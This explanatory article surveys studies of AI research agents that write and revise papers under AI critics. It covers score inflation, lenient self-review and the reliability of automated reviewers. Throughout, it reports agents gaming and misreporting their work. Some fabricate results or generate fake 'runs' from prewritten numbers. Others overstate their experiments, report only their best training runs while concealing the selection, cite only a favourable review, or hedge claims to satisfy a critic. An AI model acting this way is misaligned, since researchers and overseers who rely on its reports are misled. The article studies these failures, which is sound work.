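In *Can AI Revise Research Papers with Human Review Feedback?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) had agents revise papers and experiments after human reviews, then compared the results with the final versions the human authors had prepared for publication. Even the best models won fewer than 10% of comparisons with human experts. The models' revisions were often incremental or unprofessional, and some may have contained fabricated data.

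This does not contradict *AppliedScientist*, because a revision can improve on the original and still be worse than the authors' own revision. The agents that Luo and colleagues tested also revised each paper only once, without a new review to respond to, and newer models may do better. The possible fabrication makes *AppliedScientist* harder to interpret, because an invented experiment can appear to resolve a weakness as well as a real one if the critic reads only the manuscript.

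Human authors also leave requested work undone. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) reports an audit that found ICLR 2025 authors promised reviewers an average of 11.8 changes per paper. About 25% of those changes never reached the final version, and experiments were among the most common omissions. An agent that can run experiments could supply some of the missing ones.

Human review scores also rise after authors respond. Kargaran and colleagues found that the average score at ICLR 2025 rose by 0.37 points, from 4.78 to 5.15. The Stanford Reviewer, which imitates scores from that conference, showed a larger gain of 0.65, but that figure is based on each paper's best revision after five rounds. The human reviewers also remembered their earlier judgements and could see the other reviewers' scores. They lowered only about 1% of their scores after the authors replied, whereas the fresh-context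 critic in *AppliedScientist* scored four of the ten published papers lower after the first revision. The human gain may therefore also include some inflation growth.

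## Do research agents judge their own papers more leniently than others do?

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, compared agents' reviews of their own papers with grades from experts. In their method, called shadow evaluation, an agent receives the main research question of a paper that is not yet public, and an author of that paper grades the agent's answer as a conference submission. In two such tests, the agent's own critic was somewhat more lenient than the experts, but its score hardly changed from round to round.

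### Two papers and their graders

Both questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The Personas paper asked whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled by changing its weights. The TabPFN paper asked for a detector that raises an alarm when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 with extra-high reasoning. Each agent had $3,000 of model credit, a separate GPU budget, web access and six days to work, including a 24-hour extension.

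The critic was a subagent (a helper that the main agent can start) told to review the paper like a qualified referee. It was a fresh-context critic, given only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form, and presumably ran on the same model as the author. The agents could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools, including the Stanford Reviewer, the held-out judge in *AppliedScientist*.

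The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help. But the experts rejected both papers because the data and experiments were poorly motivated, the papers lacked new contributions and the prose was nearly unreadable. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

| Reviewer | Personas | TabPFN |
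|---|---|---|
| Agent's own critic | 3, 4, 4, 4 out of 10 | 4 out of 10 in all ten reviews |
| Stanford Reviewer | Accept, both times | Accept, both times |
| Author of the original paper | 2 out of 6 (Reject) | 1 out of 6 (Strong Reject) |

### Did the critic become more lenient?

The critic labelled its 4 a "Weak Reject", but Kirgis and colleagues call its reviews inflated relative to the experts'. The critic scored out of 10 and the experts out of 6. If both scales run evenly from 1 to the top, a 4 on the critic's scale corresponds to about 2.7 on the experts', which makes the inflation about 0.7 points for Personas and 1.7 for TabPFN. These figures are rough, since a step may not mean the same on both forms.

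The experts graded only the final versions, so the growth in inflation can't be calculated directly, but the critic's scores limit how large it could have been. After the first review, the critic's score rose by one point out of ten for Personas and did not rise for TabPFN. Unless the revisions made the papers worse, inflation grew by at most one point for Personas and not at all for TabPFN. Some of that one point may be real improvement, because the agent ran stronger experiments in response to the first review. The critic's leniency therefore stayed roughly constant, as in loop A of the invented example near the beginning, though here the reported gain was close to zero.

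A critic that gave nearly everything a 4 would also produce a score that never moves. In the Personas run, the critic listed 10 weaknesses in the first of its four reviews and 20 in the last, but the last three scores were identical. In the TabPFN run, the number of weaknesses ranged from 9 to 18. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that, with two bad papers, they cannot say whether the critic was recognising quality or rejecting everything. Giving the same critic the two human-written submissions would help settle this.

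The experts' grades are also an imperfect reference. Each paper had one grader, who knew that an AI had written it and had already answered the question in a different way. These graders may have been harsher than ordinary reviewers, which would make the inflation figures too high. David Africa, who graded Personas, rated his confidence at 4 out of 5, and Viet Nguyen, who graded TabPFN, at 5.

Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators whether the agent's final self-review would be more or less critical than the human review. Six expected it to be less critical, three more critical, and three thought it would depend.

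### Answering criticism with caveats

The critic noticed many of the faults that the experts later considered decisive. Africa objected that the five main personality traits looked hand-picked, and the critic had called them "hand-picked" and "the friendliest possible case". Nguyen objected that the TabPFN paper tried a few signals, failed, and concluded that no signal could work. The critic had written that a null result over six hand-designed statistics did not establish that conclusion. But the critic put these objections in long lists with minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight.

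When a review criticized the basis of a paper, the agents narrowed its claims and added caveats until they could describe it as "honest". Within 14 hours, the TabPFN agent had considered and rejected six approaches. It had more than 100 hours left but never looked for another. Instead it changed the goal, arguing that a detector of the requested kind could not exist, and put a negative-results paper through ten rounds of review. Adding a caveat that six signals are too few to support this conclusion does not produce the missing detector.

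The caveats persuaded neither kind of reader. Nguyen called the paper's honesty commendable and praised how well it stated its limitations, but gave it the lowest possible score. Africa found the Personas paper so heavily hedged that it was hard to tell what the agent had done. In its last review, the critic complained of "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers". This failure differs from the one in the rewriting experiments, where edits raised an AI reviewer's score. Here the author revised to meet the critic's objections, but the prose got worse and the score did not change.

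The Stanford Reviewer, an external tool, recommended accepting early drafts of both papers, while the other tools and the agent's own critic gave much less favourable reviews. Both agents gave the acceptance too much weight and cited it in their final reports. An agent can therefore present an inflated view of its work by choosing which review to mention, even if its critic hasn't changed. The Stanford Reviewer's four acceptances are also a reason to distrust how high its scores are in *AppliedScientist*, though not necessarily the gains in those scores.

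Kirgis and colleagues suggest that better-calibrated reviews might have led the agents to change course. That is possible, but it isn't obvious that a score of 2 would have changed their behavior when a 4 had not. The agents had already received repeated rejections and did little in response. Each spent only about 40% of its model credit, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its critic had rejected the paper again.

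The agents also did not falsify results to get a better review. Kirgis and colleagues read the raw model calls and the code, and found that the agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence didn't support them. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. In *Into the Unknown*, by contrast, nine agents wrote 135 follow-up papers on scientists' unpublished research directions, and 114 of them failed an integrity check, most often for describing work that nobody had done or giving numbers that contradicted the records.

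### The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN test with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to check whether the agent software had caused the result. Whenever the agent writing the paper stopped with budget left, another GPT-5.6 Sol model read the PDF, filled in a NeurIPS review and returned it to that agent.

This agent had the opposite budgeting problem. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours unused and only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. It found a real dataset that had shifted, whereas the first agents had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. But the experiments were again too small, the paper had no new contribution, and the agent reported a negative finding. The critic kept rejecting the drafts, which Kirgis and colleagues considered appropriate. The repeat supports the finding that same-model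 critics can keep rejecting drafts, but their account gives no expert score, so it doesn't show how lenient this critic was.

Kirgis and colleagues plan further runs on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. According to a companion essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the tests will be repeated regularly. The existing results are for models from mid-2026 and may not apply to later ones.

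### A reviewer from another model family

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* used newer models but did not test a critic that was the same model as the author. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the papers. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the first draft of each of five papers with full access to the run records, and GPT-6.1 Sol had two hours to revise. Two outside AI reviewers, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, then each read the final PDFs twice, without the code or records.

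All three reviewers scored the papers from 1 to 5 on six criteria. The table gives averages over the five papers.

| Criterion | Opus 5.5 in the loop, first drafts | Gemini 4 Argon, final papers | Muse Wonder, final papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 3.6 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Verifiability | 5.0 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| Novelty | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Generality | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Usefulness | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
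| Clarity | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

The reviewer in the loop gave a higher average than both outside reviewers only for verifiability, which was reasonable because it had rerun each study and reproduced the numbers, and they could not. It gave the lowest average of the three for correctness. It may have been more demanding, or the papers may have improved by the time the outside reviewers read them. Outside reviewers' scores for the first drafts would have distinguished between these explanations.

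The outside reviewers also differed from each other by more than most of these gaps. On a scale from 1 to 10, Gemini gave the papers 5.4 on average and Muse gave them 4.1. For a paper on temperature forecasts, Opus, the reviewer in the loop, had asked for only minor revision of the first draft. Gemini also asked for minor revision of the final version, but one of Muse's two reviews recommended rejection. Whether Opus looks lenient on that paper therefore depends on which outside reviewer it is compared with. No humans have graded the papers yet, though a human evaluation is planned.

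The loop also gave the author little opportunity to work toward a score, because there was only one review and one revision, with no second score. The absence of visible inflation here is therefore weak evidence about loops in which the same critic reviews the work repeatedly.

### Testing The AI Scientist's reviewer on human papers

Developers often justify an automated reviewer by showing that it agrees with human decisions on human papers. The main example is the reviewer built for The AI Scientist. It runs on OpenAI's o4-mini and writes five separate reviews, and then a model acting as area chair (the person who weighs the reviews at a conference) makes the final decision. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, which appeared in *Nature* in March 2026, compared the reviewer's decisions with those made at ICLR.

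The main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. Guessing gives about 50%. The automated reviewer scored 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024 and 66% on papers from 2025, which o4-mini could not have seen in training. Human reviewers also scored 66%.

The two kinds of reviewer made very different mistakes, however.

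| Reviewer | Rejected papers it would accept | Accepted papers it would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Human committee | 17% | 52% |
| Automated reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | 45% | 17% |
| Automated reviewer, 2025 papers | 52% | 17% |

The automated reviewer would have accepted about half of the papers that ICLR rejected. This is a serious fault in a critic that decides when an agent can stop revising, especially when good papers are rare. ICLR had accepted about 44% of the papers in the 2025 sample. At that rate, about 56% of the papers the reviewer accepts were also accepted by ICLR. If only 10% of an agent's drafts deserved acceptance and the error rates stayed the same, 15% of the drafts the reviewer accepted would deserve it, compared with 24% at the human committee's error rates.

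The human figures come from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two committees judged the same papers, so the figures measure how well one committee predicts the other. The automated reviewer predicted decisions on different papers at a different conference. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* acknowledges that the comparison is not exact and adds that no better data were available.

AI reviewers have also done well in other tests on human-written papers. *ReviewerToo* (2025), a system for AI-assisted peer review, correctly predicted acceptance or rejection for 81.8% of 1,963 ICLR 2025 submissions, compared with 83.9% for the average human reviewer.

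The AI Scientist's developers then used their reviewer to score papers by The AI Scientist. The scores rose with newer underlying models and approached the borderline for a conference workshop. There is much less human evidence on those papers. The developers picked three manuscripts, filtering by hand at each stage, and submitted them to an ICLR 2025 workshop that accepted about 70% of its submissions. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which were high enough for acceptance, but the developers withdrew it as planned. The other two fell short. The developers themselves judged that one paper met the workshop standard and none met that of the main conference. This roughly agrees with the automated scores, but three selected papers cannot show how often the automated reviewer scores the rest too high.

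### Are human reviewers any better?

Human reviewing is so noisy that disagreement with it does not prove an error. NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second run. The 52% in the table above reflects the same instability.

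This noise makes a single human grade a poor measure of inflation for a single paper, and two shadow evaluations are too few to average it out. The experts' specific objections, many of which the agent's critic shared, are a stronger reason to trust these evaluations than the exact scores are.

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) also presents evidence that AI reviews can be better than those of good human reviewers. The study used 124 papers submitted to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on drafts before journal submission. The experts had written 134 reviews, and 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated the reviews they received as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, once with the instructions given to the experts and once with a specially written prompt and web search.

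GPT-5.5 compared the reviews without knowing which were human, and former journal editors judged a sample. The AI reviews won on every criterion by wide margins. They cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. Because an AI judge might favor AI prose, King and Worthington also tested the effect of rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. Earlier comparisons had mixed results. King and Worthington cite one on 119 medical articles, in which the human reports raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's, and another on 40 cardiology manuscripts, in which editors preferred AI reviews on five of seven criteria.

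Opus 4.8 was also the model in the main shadow evaluations, where it was too lenient as a critic and could not make good use of the reviews as an author. The results are compatible, because a critic can explain a paper's faults well and still rate it too highly, and an author can respond to excellent advice by adding a caveat. rapidPeer asks reviewers for comments that will help the author and tells them not to focus on whether a paper meets a particular standard, so King and Worthington tested the quality of the comments, not the accuracy of a score. They also did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers.

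AI reviewers have also become much better at finding errors. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, built a benchmark of errors in papers that evaluate public policies. The first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors, and by February 2026 the best models found five in six. In July, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol found 99% in the part of the benchmark with single errors. But a paper's score also depends on how heavily the reviewer penalizes each error. In Alexander's experiment with planted faults, a wrong headline result lowered the average grade by only three percentage points.

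### Why a good reviewer can be a poor target

A critic may predict human decisions well by relying on features that usually accompany good research. Careful teams tend to run ablations, compare their method with strong baselines and discuss its limitations, so a critic that rewards a thorough ablation section will often be right about human papers. Once an author learns what the critic rewards, it can add the section without doing the careful work that normally accompanies it. Baumann and colleagues found a case where a model had invented the ablation results. The critic may be as accurate as ever on ordinary submissions, but an ablation section from such an author no longer indicates careful research.

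This can happen without deception. An author can satisfy a critic that reliably detects false or unsupported claims by finding better evidence or by claiming less. Claiming less is easier, and if the author always does that, the loop ends with a paper that contains no errors and is not worth reading. The TabPFN agent did this to some extent. Its critic did not reward the result, presumably because the NeurIPS form also covers significance and originality, but a loop that stopped when no unsupported claims remained might well have accepted it.

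Tests on conference submissions are also easier than the critic's task in a revision loop, because submissions differ widely in quality, while successive drafts of one paper may differ only slightly. If quality varies across submissions with a standard deviation of 1 point and the critic's errors are equally large, its scores have a correlation of 0.71 with quality. If the standard deviation among drafts of one paper is only 0.3 points, errors of the same size reduce the correlation to 0.29. The true figure could be higher, because an error that shifts every draft's score equally does not change their ranking. It could also be lower, because an author who edits to please the critic introduces new scoring errors, most of which raise the score.

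A better test would therefore check whether changes in the critic's score over many loops predict changes in blinded experts' scores. Including some drafts whose author had received the critic's comments but not its score would also help. If the critic's scores tracked the experts' scores less well when the author could see the critic's scores, the cause would be that the author was using the score as a target, not that the critic was generally weak at judging AI-written papers.

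## What does a critic miss when it reads only the manuscript?

A critic that reads only the manuscript, like the one in *AppliedScientist*, can notice that a table contradicts the text. It can't check whether any experiment produced the numbers in the table. Three kinds of fault can therefore get past it:

- An error is a reporting mistake, such as giving a standard deviation where the mean belongs.
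- An overstatement describes real work but claims more than the work supports.
- A fabrication reports a result or an experiment that never existed.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, compared reviews with and without run records on 117 papers written by agents. In a test bed called ResearchArena, they gave short guidelines to three coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (Opus 4.6), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.4) and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code (K2.5). Each agent made three attempts in each of 13 areas of computer science, and in each attempt it chose an idea, ran experiments and wrote a paper. At each stage, it scored its own work and revised it if the score fell below a threshold, for up to three rounds. The papers therefore came from a self-refinement loop in which the same model produced and critiqued the work.

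The Stanford Reviewer then scored the finished manuscripts. All three agents also reviewed every paper with read-only access to its code, logs and result files. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 10, with differences calculated before rounding.

| Agent that wrote the papers | Stanford Reviewer, manuscript only | Three agents, with run records | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.59 | −0.85 |
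| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | −0.42 |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | −0.86 |

Based on their manuscripts alone, Claude Code's papers were about as good as the average ICLR 2025 submission, which the Stanford Reviewer would score at 5.42. But after inspecting the records, Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading conference.

The drop in scores does not measure the effect of the records, because the reviewers changed too. Kimi Code gave the papers 5.7 on average even with the records, while Claude Code gave 3.9 and Codex 2.9. If Kimi Code had been the only reviewer with access, all three agents' scores would have risen. Having the same agents also review the papers without the records would have isolated the effect of access.

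Comparing papers within each type of review avoids part of this problem, since a reviewer's general severity cancels out. The Stanford Reviewer gave higher scores to Codex's and Kimi Code's papers in fields that need GPUs, such as computer vision, than to their other papers. Reviewers who had the records scored the GPU papers slightly lower than the others for Codex and half a point lower for Kimi Code. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents can write polished papers in these popular fields but have more trouble running the experiments.

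A critic that reads only the manuscript can miss serious problems that show up in the records. Kimi Code's paper on differential privacy in compressed models got 5.3 from the Stanford Reviewer, the highest score of any of Kimi Code's 39 papers. All three reviewers with access to the records, including Kimi Code itself, gave it 0.

The Stanford Reviewer also had trouble separating good human papers from weaker ones. Its average scores for 100 accepted and 100 rejected ICLR papers differed by only 0.25 points, compared with 1.52 for human reviewers. Human reviewers' larger gap is partly expected, because the conference used their scores to decide which papers to accept. Still, 0.25 points is less than half the gain the Stanford Reviewer recorded in *AppliedScientist*, so that larger gain need not mean a paper has moved from rejection to acceptance.

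### What counted as a mismatch?

Two of the researchers inspected each paper alongside its records. They report mismatches in 31% of Claude Code's papers, 5% of Codex's and 77% of Kimi Code's. However, a table on Zhang and colleagues' project page shows that these percentages cover only papers whose results differ from the output files and whose settings or components also differ from the code. The table lists papers with only one of these mismatches separately.

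| Mismatch with run records (39 papers per agent) | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results only | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Settings only | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Both | 12 (31%) | 2 (5%) | 30 (77%) |
| Any mismatch | 28 (72%) | 5 (13%) | 39 (100%) |

The last row, which adds up the other three, shows that most of Claude Code's papers and all of Kimi Code's misdescribed the work in some way. Codex did much better, partly because it attempted less. Many of its papers were small pilot studies, and the inspectors judged 41% of them to have too little experimental evidence.

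Zhang and colleagues classify all these mismatches as fabricated results, but their case studies also include overstatement and error. A Claude Code paper on compilers overstated its testing, reporting 87 benchmark programs when the records supported only 20. Kimi Code fabricated results in its paper on adapting vision models, using code that contained prewritten benchmark results and generated "runs" by adding random variation to them. In another Kimi Code paper, on scheduling computer tasks, the code had bugs and its output contradicted the text, so at least some of the fault was error. The published counts do not separate these cases, so 77% is not a fabrication rate. The fake references category is similarly broad because it includes real publications cited with the wrong details.

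### What did self-review change?

An appendix to the ResearchArena paper shows how agents' self-scores changed when the agents revised their work. Each cell below gives the average change per round, then the share of rounds in which the score rose.

| Agent | Idea | Experiments | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | +2.1 (100%) | +2.2 (88%) | 0.0 (43%) |
| Codex | +0.4 (35%) | +2.0 (78%) | +1.5 (64%) |
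| Kimi Code | +3.0 (100%) | +2.2 (91%) | +1.6 (61%) |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that self-refinement works well for ideas and experiments but does little for the writing, where scores tend to stay the same or fall. Claude Code's writing scores fit that pattern, but Codex and Kimi Code raised their own scores in most rounds of rewriting, by about 1.5 points on average.

These gains are all in self-scores, and nobody outside the loop scored the intermediate versions. The agents also revised only work they had scored low, so some scores would have risen on a second reading without any changes. Kimi Code's self-score for experiments rose in 91% of revision rounds, yet all of its final papers contained a mismatch. The inspectors saw only the final versions, so they couldn't tell whether revision had removed mismatches or added them.

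The same appendix uses "reviewer-severity drift" to mean differences in severity between the three agents when they reviewed finished papers, not a critic becoming more lenient over successive rounds. Kimi Code gave its own papers 5.0 on average, while Claude Code gave those same papers 3.2 and Codex gave them 1.9. Most of that gap reflects Kimi Code's general leniency. Given each reviewer's usual severity and the average quality of each agent's papers, the three agents rated their own papers only about 0.2 to 0.6 points higher than expected.

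### When a critic asks for a missing experiment

Revision can also add unsupported claims. Suppose a critic lists a missing ablation as a major weakness. The author can run the ablation, admit that it has not done so, or write a paragraph and a table as if it had. A critic that sees only the next manuscript can't tell a real ablation from a plausible invented one. Either one removes the objection and can raise the self-score, even though an invented result makes the paper worse. Inventing the result also takes much less time than running the ablation.

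The pressure to fabricate is greatest when the loop cannot run experiments. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) describe such a loop in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*. Their system, Jr. AI Scientist, starts from a published paper and its code, tries to improve the method, and writes a new paper about the result. After the experiments end, a writing agent revises the draft three times, partly in response to reviews by GPT-4o. If a review asks for a new experiment, the agent can only draw on saved results, acknowledge the gap or make something up. Miyai and colleagues list review-score hacking and the difficulty of detecting fabricated descriptions among the risks they found during development.

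The researchers also found that higher-scoring papers could contain more false content. The system wrote six papers from each of three starting papers, and DeepReviewer, a separate reviewing model, scored all 18. For one starting paper, the researchers read the manuscripts, results and code and chose a paper that had scored 6. Two others had scored 6.25 and 6.5 but contained more hallucinated numbers and claims. DeepReviewer was held out, meaning the writing agent never saw its reviews. This did not help here, because a judge that reads only the manuscript can miss the same false numbers as the critic inside the loop.

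This comparison covers a few finished papers from a single starting point, so it does not show how often hallucinations occur or whether they entered during drafting or in response to a review. The invented ablation in Baumann and colleagues' rewriting experiment is a more direct example, but they inspected only five papers, all with large score gains, so it does not give a general rate either.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

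In *Into the Unknown*, 114 of 135 papers failed an integrity check, which might suggest that agents invent results on a large scale. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked the benchmark's released files to find out why the papers failed. They examined only the submitted papers, not successive drafts, so they could not measure the effect of revision.

The problems the benchmark's AI judge found were mostly differences between the paper and the work. Checks that the paper matched the code failed 52% of the time, checks that numbers could be traced to a source failed 38%, and checks for hard-coded results failed only 1%. In typical cases, a paper described 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten random seeds when the agent had run nine.

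The researchers traced individual numbers in 18 of the papers. Of 211 numbers that reported results, 158 came from the right source, 47 appeared in the agent's files only as the value of something else, and six did not appear at all. In one paper, the accuracy reported for a new method was that of the baseline. Others gave the result of one seed as the average of several. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had deliberately oversampled numbers that were easy to trace. After adjusting for this, they estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed values from the agent's files. The adjusted figures imply that roughly a quarter to a third of all reported numbers lacked the right source.

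The split between misattribution and invention is less certain than these counts suggest. The agents' files contain so many numbers that a wrong one will often match something by chance. To measure this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues added seven units to the last decimal place of reported numbers, and about 87% of the altered values still appeared somewhere in the files. An invented number would therefore usually have a match too, and an annotator could label it misattributed. One paper estimated computing overhead as a multiplier of 1.57, which matched a log line for a step that took 1.57 seconds. That could easily be a coincidence. A match with the same measurement for the baseline is much better evidence of misattribution.

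A number missing from an agent's saved output isn't proof of fabrication, since the agent may have calculated the value without saving it. The study is fairly good evidence that many reported numbers lack the right source, but weaker evidence of how they came to be wrong.

Checking whether a number appears in the files is not enough. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter program that also compares the words around a number with the labels in the result files. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were traceable. But it certified only about a third of traceable numbers, and most of the numbers it could not certify were also traceable. A review loop that treated every uncertified number as false would push the author to delete sound results.

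### Critics that have the records but do not use them

Access to the records helps only if the critic reads them carefully. In ResearchArena, Kimi Code made the most superficial checks of the three reviewers and sometimes raised false alarms. Reviewers with the records still gave the compiler paper with the inflated number of benchmarks an average score of 5.33, only slightly below the 5.6 it got on the manuscript alone.

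A model can accept a misattributed number even when given selected, relevant evidence. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues showed Claude Opus 5.5 each number in context, along with the three best matches from the files, it accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed numbers as correct. Verdicts on whole papers also varied with the judge. In a sample of 30 papers, the official judge, GPT-6-Astra, passed six for integrity, while Opus 5.5 passed 12 using the same criteria but different software.

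A critic may also read the author's account of the records instead of the records themselves. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to take a machine-learning idea to a finished paper with little human help. Gemini 2.5 Pro planned the experiments and evaluated their results, and Claude Code ran them and wrote the paper. Three attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper accepted by Agents4Science 2025, a conference for research by AI systems.

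The evaluating agent could open any file in the project, but it relied on reports instead of the raw logs. Claude Code had written those reports during the experiments and had stressed whatever looked positive. The evaluating agent repeatedly declared success despite clear failures. Agents also went on to test a hypothesis when their baseline performed 95% below published results, which made any comparison meaningless. In the attempt that led to the accepted paper, a person had to point out that some output was degenerate.

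Some of the reports may have described a different experiment from the one planned. When training took too long, Claude Code tended to treat the delay as a bug and switch to a simpler method. In one attempt, it replaced a planning algorithm that was central to the idea with a standard technique. A reader told, accurately, that the code had run successfully would not know that the experiment no longer tested the hypothesis.

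Trehan and Chopra describe these failures without counting them, and four attempts are too few to estimate how common they are. Their system had an agent for revising ideas after failed experiments, but it rarely ran because people stopped most failed attempts themselves. The account is therefore evidence about how a critic misjudges results, but it doesn't show what happens over many rounds of revision.

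### Choosing the best of many runs

Some misleading results would pass even a careful comparison with the output files. An agent can train the same model many times and report only the best run. The reported number is real and comes from the right method, but it is partly due to luck.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports agents doing this in InnovationEval, which tests whether an agent can discover a machine-learning technique that matches one from a recent human paper it has not seen. According to a summary with the same title by Owen and Bye (2026), the human technique was a way for a model to learn from its earlier mistakes. The best agents achieved 15% of its performance gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time.

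As Alfaqeeh and colleagues recount the findings, agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed they were aware of it. After Owen removed selection that went beyond the rules of the task, little of the claimed improvement remained. The runs took place and the numbers were real, so this is overstatement rather than fabrication. The finding does not measure inflation in a review loop, because the agents selected among training runs, not among drafts that a critic had scored.

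Choosing the best of several runs inflates the reported result, just as choosing the best of several noisy review scores does, and choosing separately for each dataset inflates it more. Suppose ten runs of equal quality vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point on each of four datasets. If the agent reports the run with the highest average across the four, luck adds about 0.77 points, because good and bad luck on different datasets partly cancel. If it reports the best run for each dataset, luck adds about 1.54 points to each score, so averaging the scores does not reduce the inflation.

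To detect selective reporting, a critic would need to know how many runs the agent had discarded. The integrity judge in *Into the Unknown* had access to the agents' working files, and it flagged a problem in only 5% of its checks for selective reporting. Selection may have been rare in those papers, or the judge may have missed it. If an agent deletes its weaker runs or never saves them, a critic that checks every number in the paper against the remaining files will find that they all match.

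## Which changes to the loop reduce inflation?

No single change to the loop addresses all four causes of false gains: noise, a shared conversation, the critic's taste, and claims the critic cannot check. The evidence on most popular remedies is about how well a critic finds faults, which is only indirectly related to how much its scores inflate.

### Starting the critic afresh

Using a critic that hasn't seen the conversation removes the part of the inflation that the conversation causes. The best evidence is still the 2024 essay experiment, in which only the scores from the critic inside the loop drifted away from the human scores.

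*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether a new session also helps a model find mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts. Song planted five errors in each, and the same model then looked for them. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were correct. Reviews in a new session scored 28.6%, while a second review in the original session scored 21.7%. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not significantly worse than a new session.

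Reviewing in a new session therefore worked better than a second review in the same session, but it may not work better than a single review. The comparison with a second review is more relevant because a self-refinement loop always reviews its work again. However, that comparison is confounded because the two sets of reviews also differed in language.

Starting the critic fresh requires one extra session per round, and the critic can no longer tell whether the author fixed earlier problems. A separate session could check this by comparing the old objections with the new draft, without giving a score. A fresh start doesn't change the critic's preferences or blind spots. The manuscript can also reveal its revision history, as when the critic in *AppliedScientist* praised a paper for correcting an earlier mistake.

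### Changing the critic's model

A critic from another model family helps less if it tends to make the same errors as the author model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two wrong answers picked at random from a four-option question would match a third of the time. Models with the same provider or architecture made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. The larger, more accurate models that a developer would most want as critics may therefore be the least independent.

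Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, argues that most of this overlap comes from hard questions. Across 27,842 questions, the median chance-adjusted agreement between models was 0.498. After also adjusting for each question's difficulty, the median remaining correlation was −0.018. Knowing a model's developer also gave almost no information about which other models it failed with.

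For a review loop, the overlap in errors matters more than its cause. If every available model struggles to see what is wrong with a proof, changing the critic won't expose the mistake. Adjusting for difficulty may also hide some shared misconceptions, because statistical models of this type usually estimate difficulty from the answers. A question that every model misunderstands in the same way therefore looks like a hard question.

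Changing the critic model also changes how high the scores are. At the Agents4Science conference, three models reviewed the same 253 papers under the same instructions, scoring them from 1 to 6. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 2.30 from GPT-5, 3.0 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.23 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. On papers that a human expert also scored, Gemini's scores differed from the expert's by 2.73 points on average, and GPT-5's by 0.91.

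The differences are as large for published work. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four models review 200 articles from leading journals. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of them, and another did so for all of them. A constant difference in severity does not make inflation grow if the same critic scores every version. But a developer who changes critics during a run, or chooses one after seeing the scores, can easily change the scores more than revision does.

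### Do panels help?

A panel of models reduces the effect of individual models' quirks, but not of the errors they share. The eight-model panel that Yuxiang Wei, Mueller and colleagues tested missed many of the weaknesses that human reviewers had named. The models' judgments changed together through rebuttal, discussion and the final decision, and discussion did not correct the errors they shared.

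In Newsroom America's account of this result, *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), the models' ratings moved closer together after they read one another's reviews, but no closer to the human ratings. In another test, nine models decided whether to accept papers. All nine disagreed with the conference on 11.2% of submissions when they worked from AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they worked from human reviews. Some of that difference is expected, because the conference based its decisions on those human reviews. The main count of missed weaknesses also does not credit the AI reviewers for problems that only they noticed, some of which may have been real.

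Baumann and colleagues likewise found that AI reviewers agreed too much, both about a single paper and across papers. If a loop uses a panel, its members should at least score the work before seeing one another's reviews. Their agreement would still be weak evidence that they are right, but it would not come from copying one another.

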